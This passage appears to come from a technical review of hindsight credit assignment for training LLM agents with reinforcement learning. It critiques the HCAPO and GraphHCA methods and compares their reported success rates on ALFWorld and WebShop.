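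$$\rho = \frac{P(y \mid h, \text{success})}{\pi(y \mid h)} = \frac{Q(h, y)}{V(h)}.$$

In the running example, the policy takes A half the time, but 80% of successful responses take A. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.6, and multiplying it by the prompt's value of 0.5 gives A's action value of 0.8. With exact probabilities, hindsight is therefore another way to calculate the advantage, and the three hard cases get the same value-difference credits as before.

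The credit depends on how the method describes the outcome. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) includes a test in which an agent first chooses between two branches. The agent's final action determines the reward on one branch, and an early coin flip determines it on the other. Both branches end with the same observation, which therefore contains no information about the first choice, and hindsight credit assignment fails.

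*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model itself as the judge. Its method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the prompt and recalculates the probability of each action the agent took, without generating alternative actions. It averages over the action's tokens, reduces the differences between scores with a temperature of 5, and divides each score by the average for the whole attempt. It then limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, multiplies it by the discounted return, standardises the result and adds it to the GRPO credit. Within successful attempts, it sets negative hindsight credits to zero.

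These steps depart from the theory, so the gradient is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. The exact ratio divides by the action's probability when the outcome is unknown, whereas HCAPO divides by the average score of the attempt's actions and can therefore favour actions that are merely predictable. For example, a routine action that the agent would almost certainly take anyway has an exact ratio of about 1, but HCAPO can score it above average.

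The formula would be wrong even with exact ratios. The original theory applies the ratio to the average return over all continuations from a state, whichever action they begin with. HCAPO applies it to the return that followed the action itself, which counts the action's effect twice. In the running example, A would get an average of 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 and B would get 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The gradient before standardisation would be 0.30 instead of 0.15.

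Failed attempts have a return of zero, and multiplying by the ratio leaves it at zero. A response that takes A and then fails therefore gets no credit for its good first step, though finer credit would help most in this case. More generally, Zhang regards a model's judgement as only a proxy for credit unless researchers calibrate it against real continuations or interventions.

HCAPO nevertheless did well on agent tasks. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over three training runs per method. Tan and colleagues took their GRPO and GiGPO figures from earlier papers, and Zhu and colleagues report different figures for the same methods.

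| Method | Reported by | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Tan and colleagues | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GRPO | Zhu and colleagues | 73.4 | 75.4 |
| GiGPO | Tan and colleagues | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| GiGPO | Zhu and colleagues | 93.8 | 82.0 |
| HCAPO | Tan and colleagues | 91.4 | 73.8 |
| GraphHCA | Zhu and colleagues | 96.9 | 82.4 |

HCAPO beats GRPO by a wide margin on ALFWorld with either set of figures. On WebShop, it leads by 7.7 points with one set and trails by 1.6 points with the other. Computing the hindsight scores took about 8.3% of the training time.

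The experiments also do not show that hindsight caused the gains. HCAPO discounts the return by 0.95 per step in the term it adds to GRPO, so the first action of an attempt that succeeds in 5 steps gets 1.67 times as much return as the first action of one that takes 15. The hindsight ratio can vary by a factor of at most 1.5. Discounting alone favours short attempts, and may partly explain why WebShop attempts averaged about 5.8 steps with HCAPO and 7.8 with GRPO. Tan and colleagues varied the weight of the whole added term, but a fairer test would keep the discount and fix the ratio at 1.

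GraphHCA estimates the ratio without a judge. It merges identical states from a group of attempts into a graph and estimates each state's chance of success from what followed, discounting longer paths. A step's raw credit is the logarithm of the estimate after the step minus the logarithm of the estimate before it. The algorithm standardises this credit among actions taken from the same state and adds it to the GRPO credit. These calculations took 0.062% of each training iteration's time.

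Unlike HCAPO, this method can reward a good step in a failed attempt if other attempts succeeded from the state that step led to. However, because of the logarithm, raising the chance of success from 0.01 to 0.02 gets as much raw credit as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8, so the gradient is no longer that of the expected return. As with GiGPO, merged visits may have different histories and therefore different true values.

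Zhu and colleagues compare GraphHCA with the basic version of HCAPO, but Tan and colleagues had also tested a version that averages each action's hindsight value with that of the next action, so that preparatory steps share the credit. On ALFWorld, this version matched GraphHCA's 96.9% with the 7-billion-parameter model. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GraphHCA scored 95.7% and this version 87.2%.
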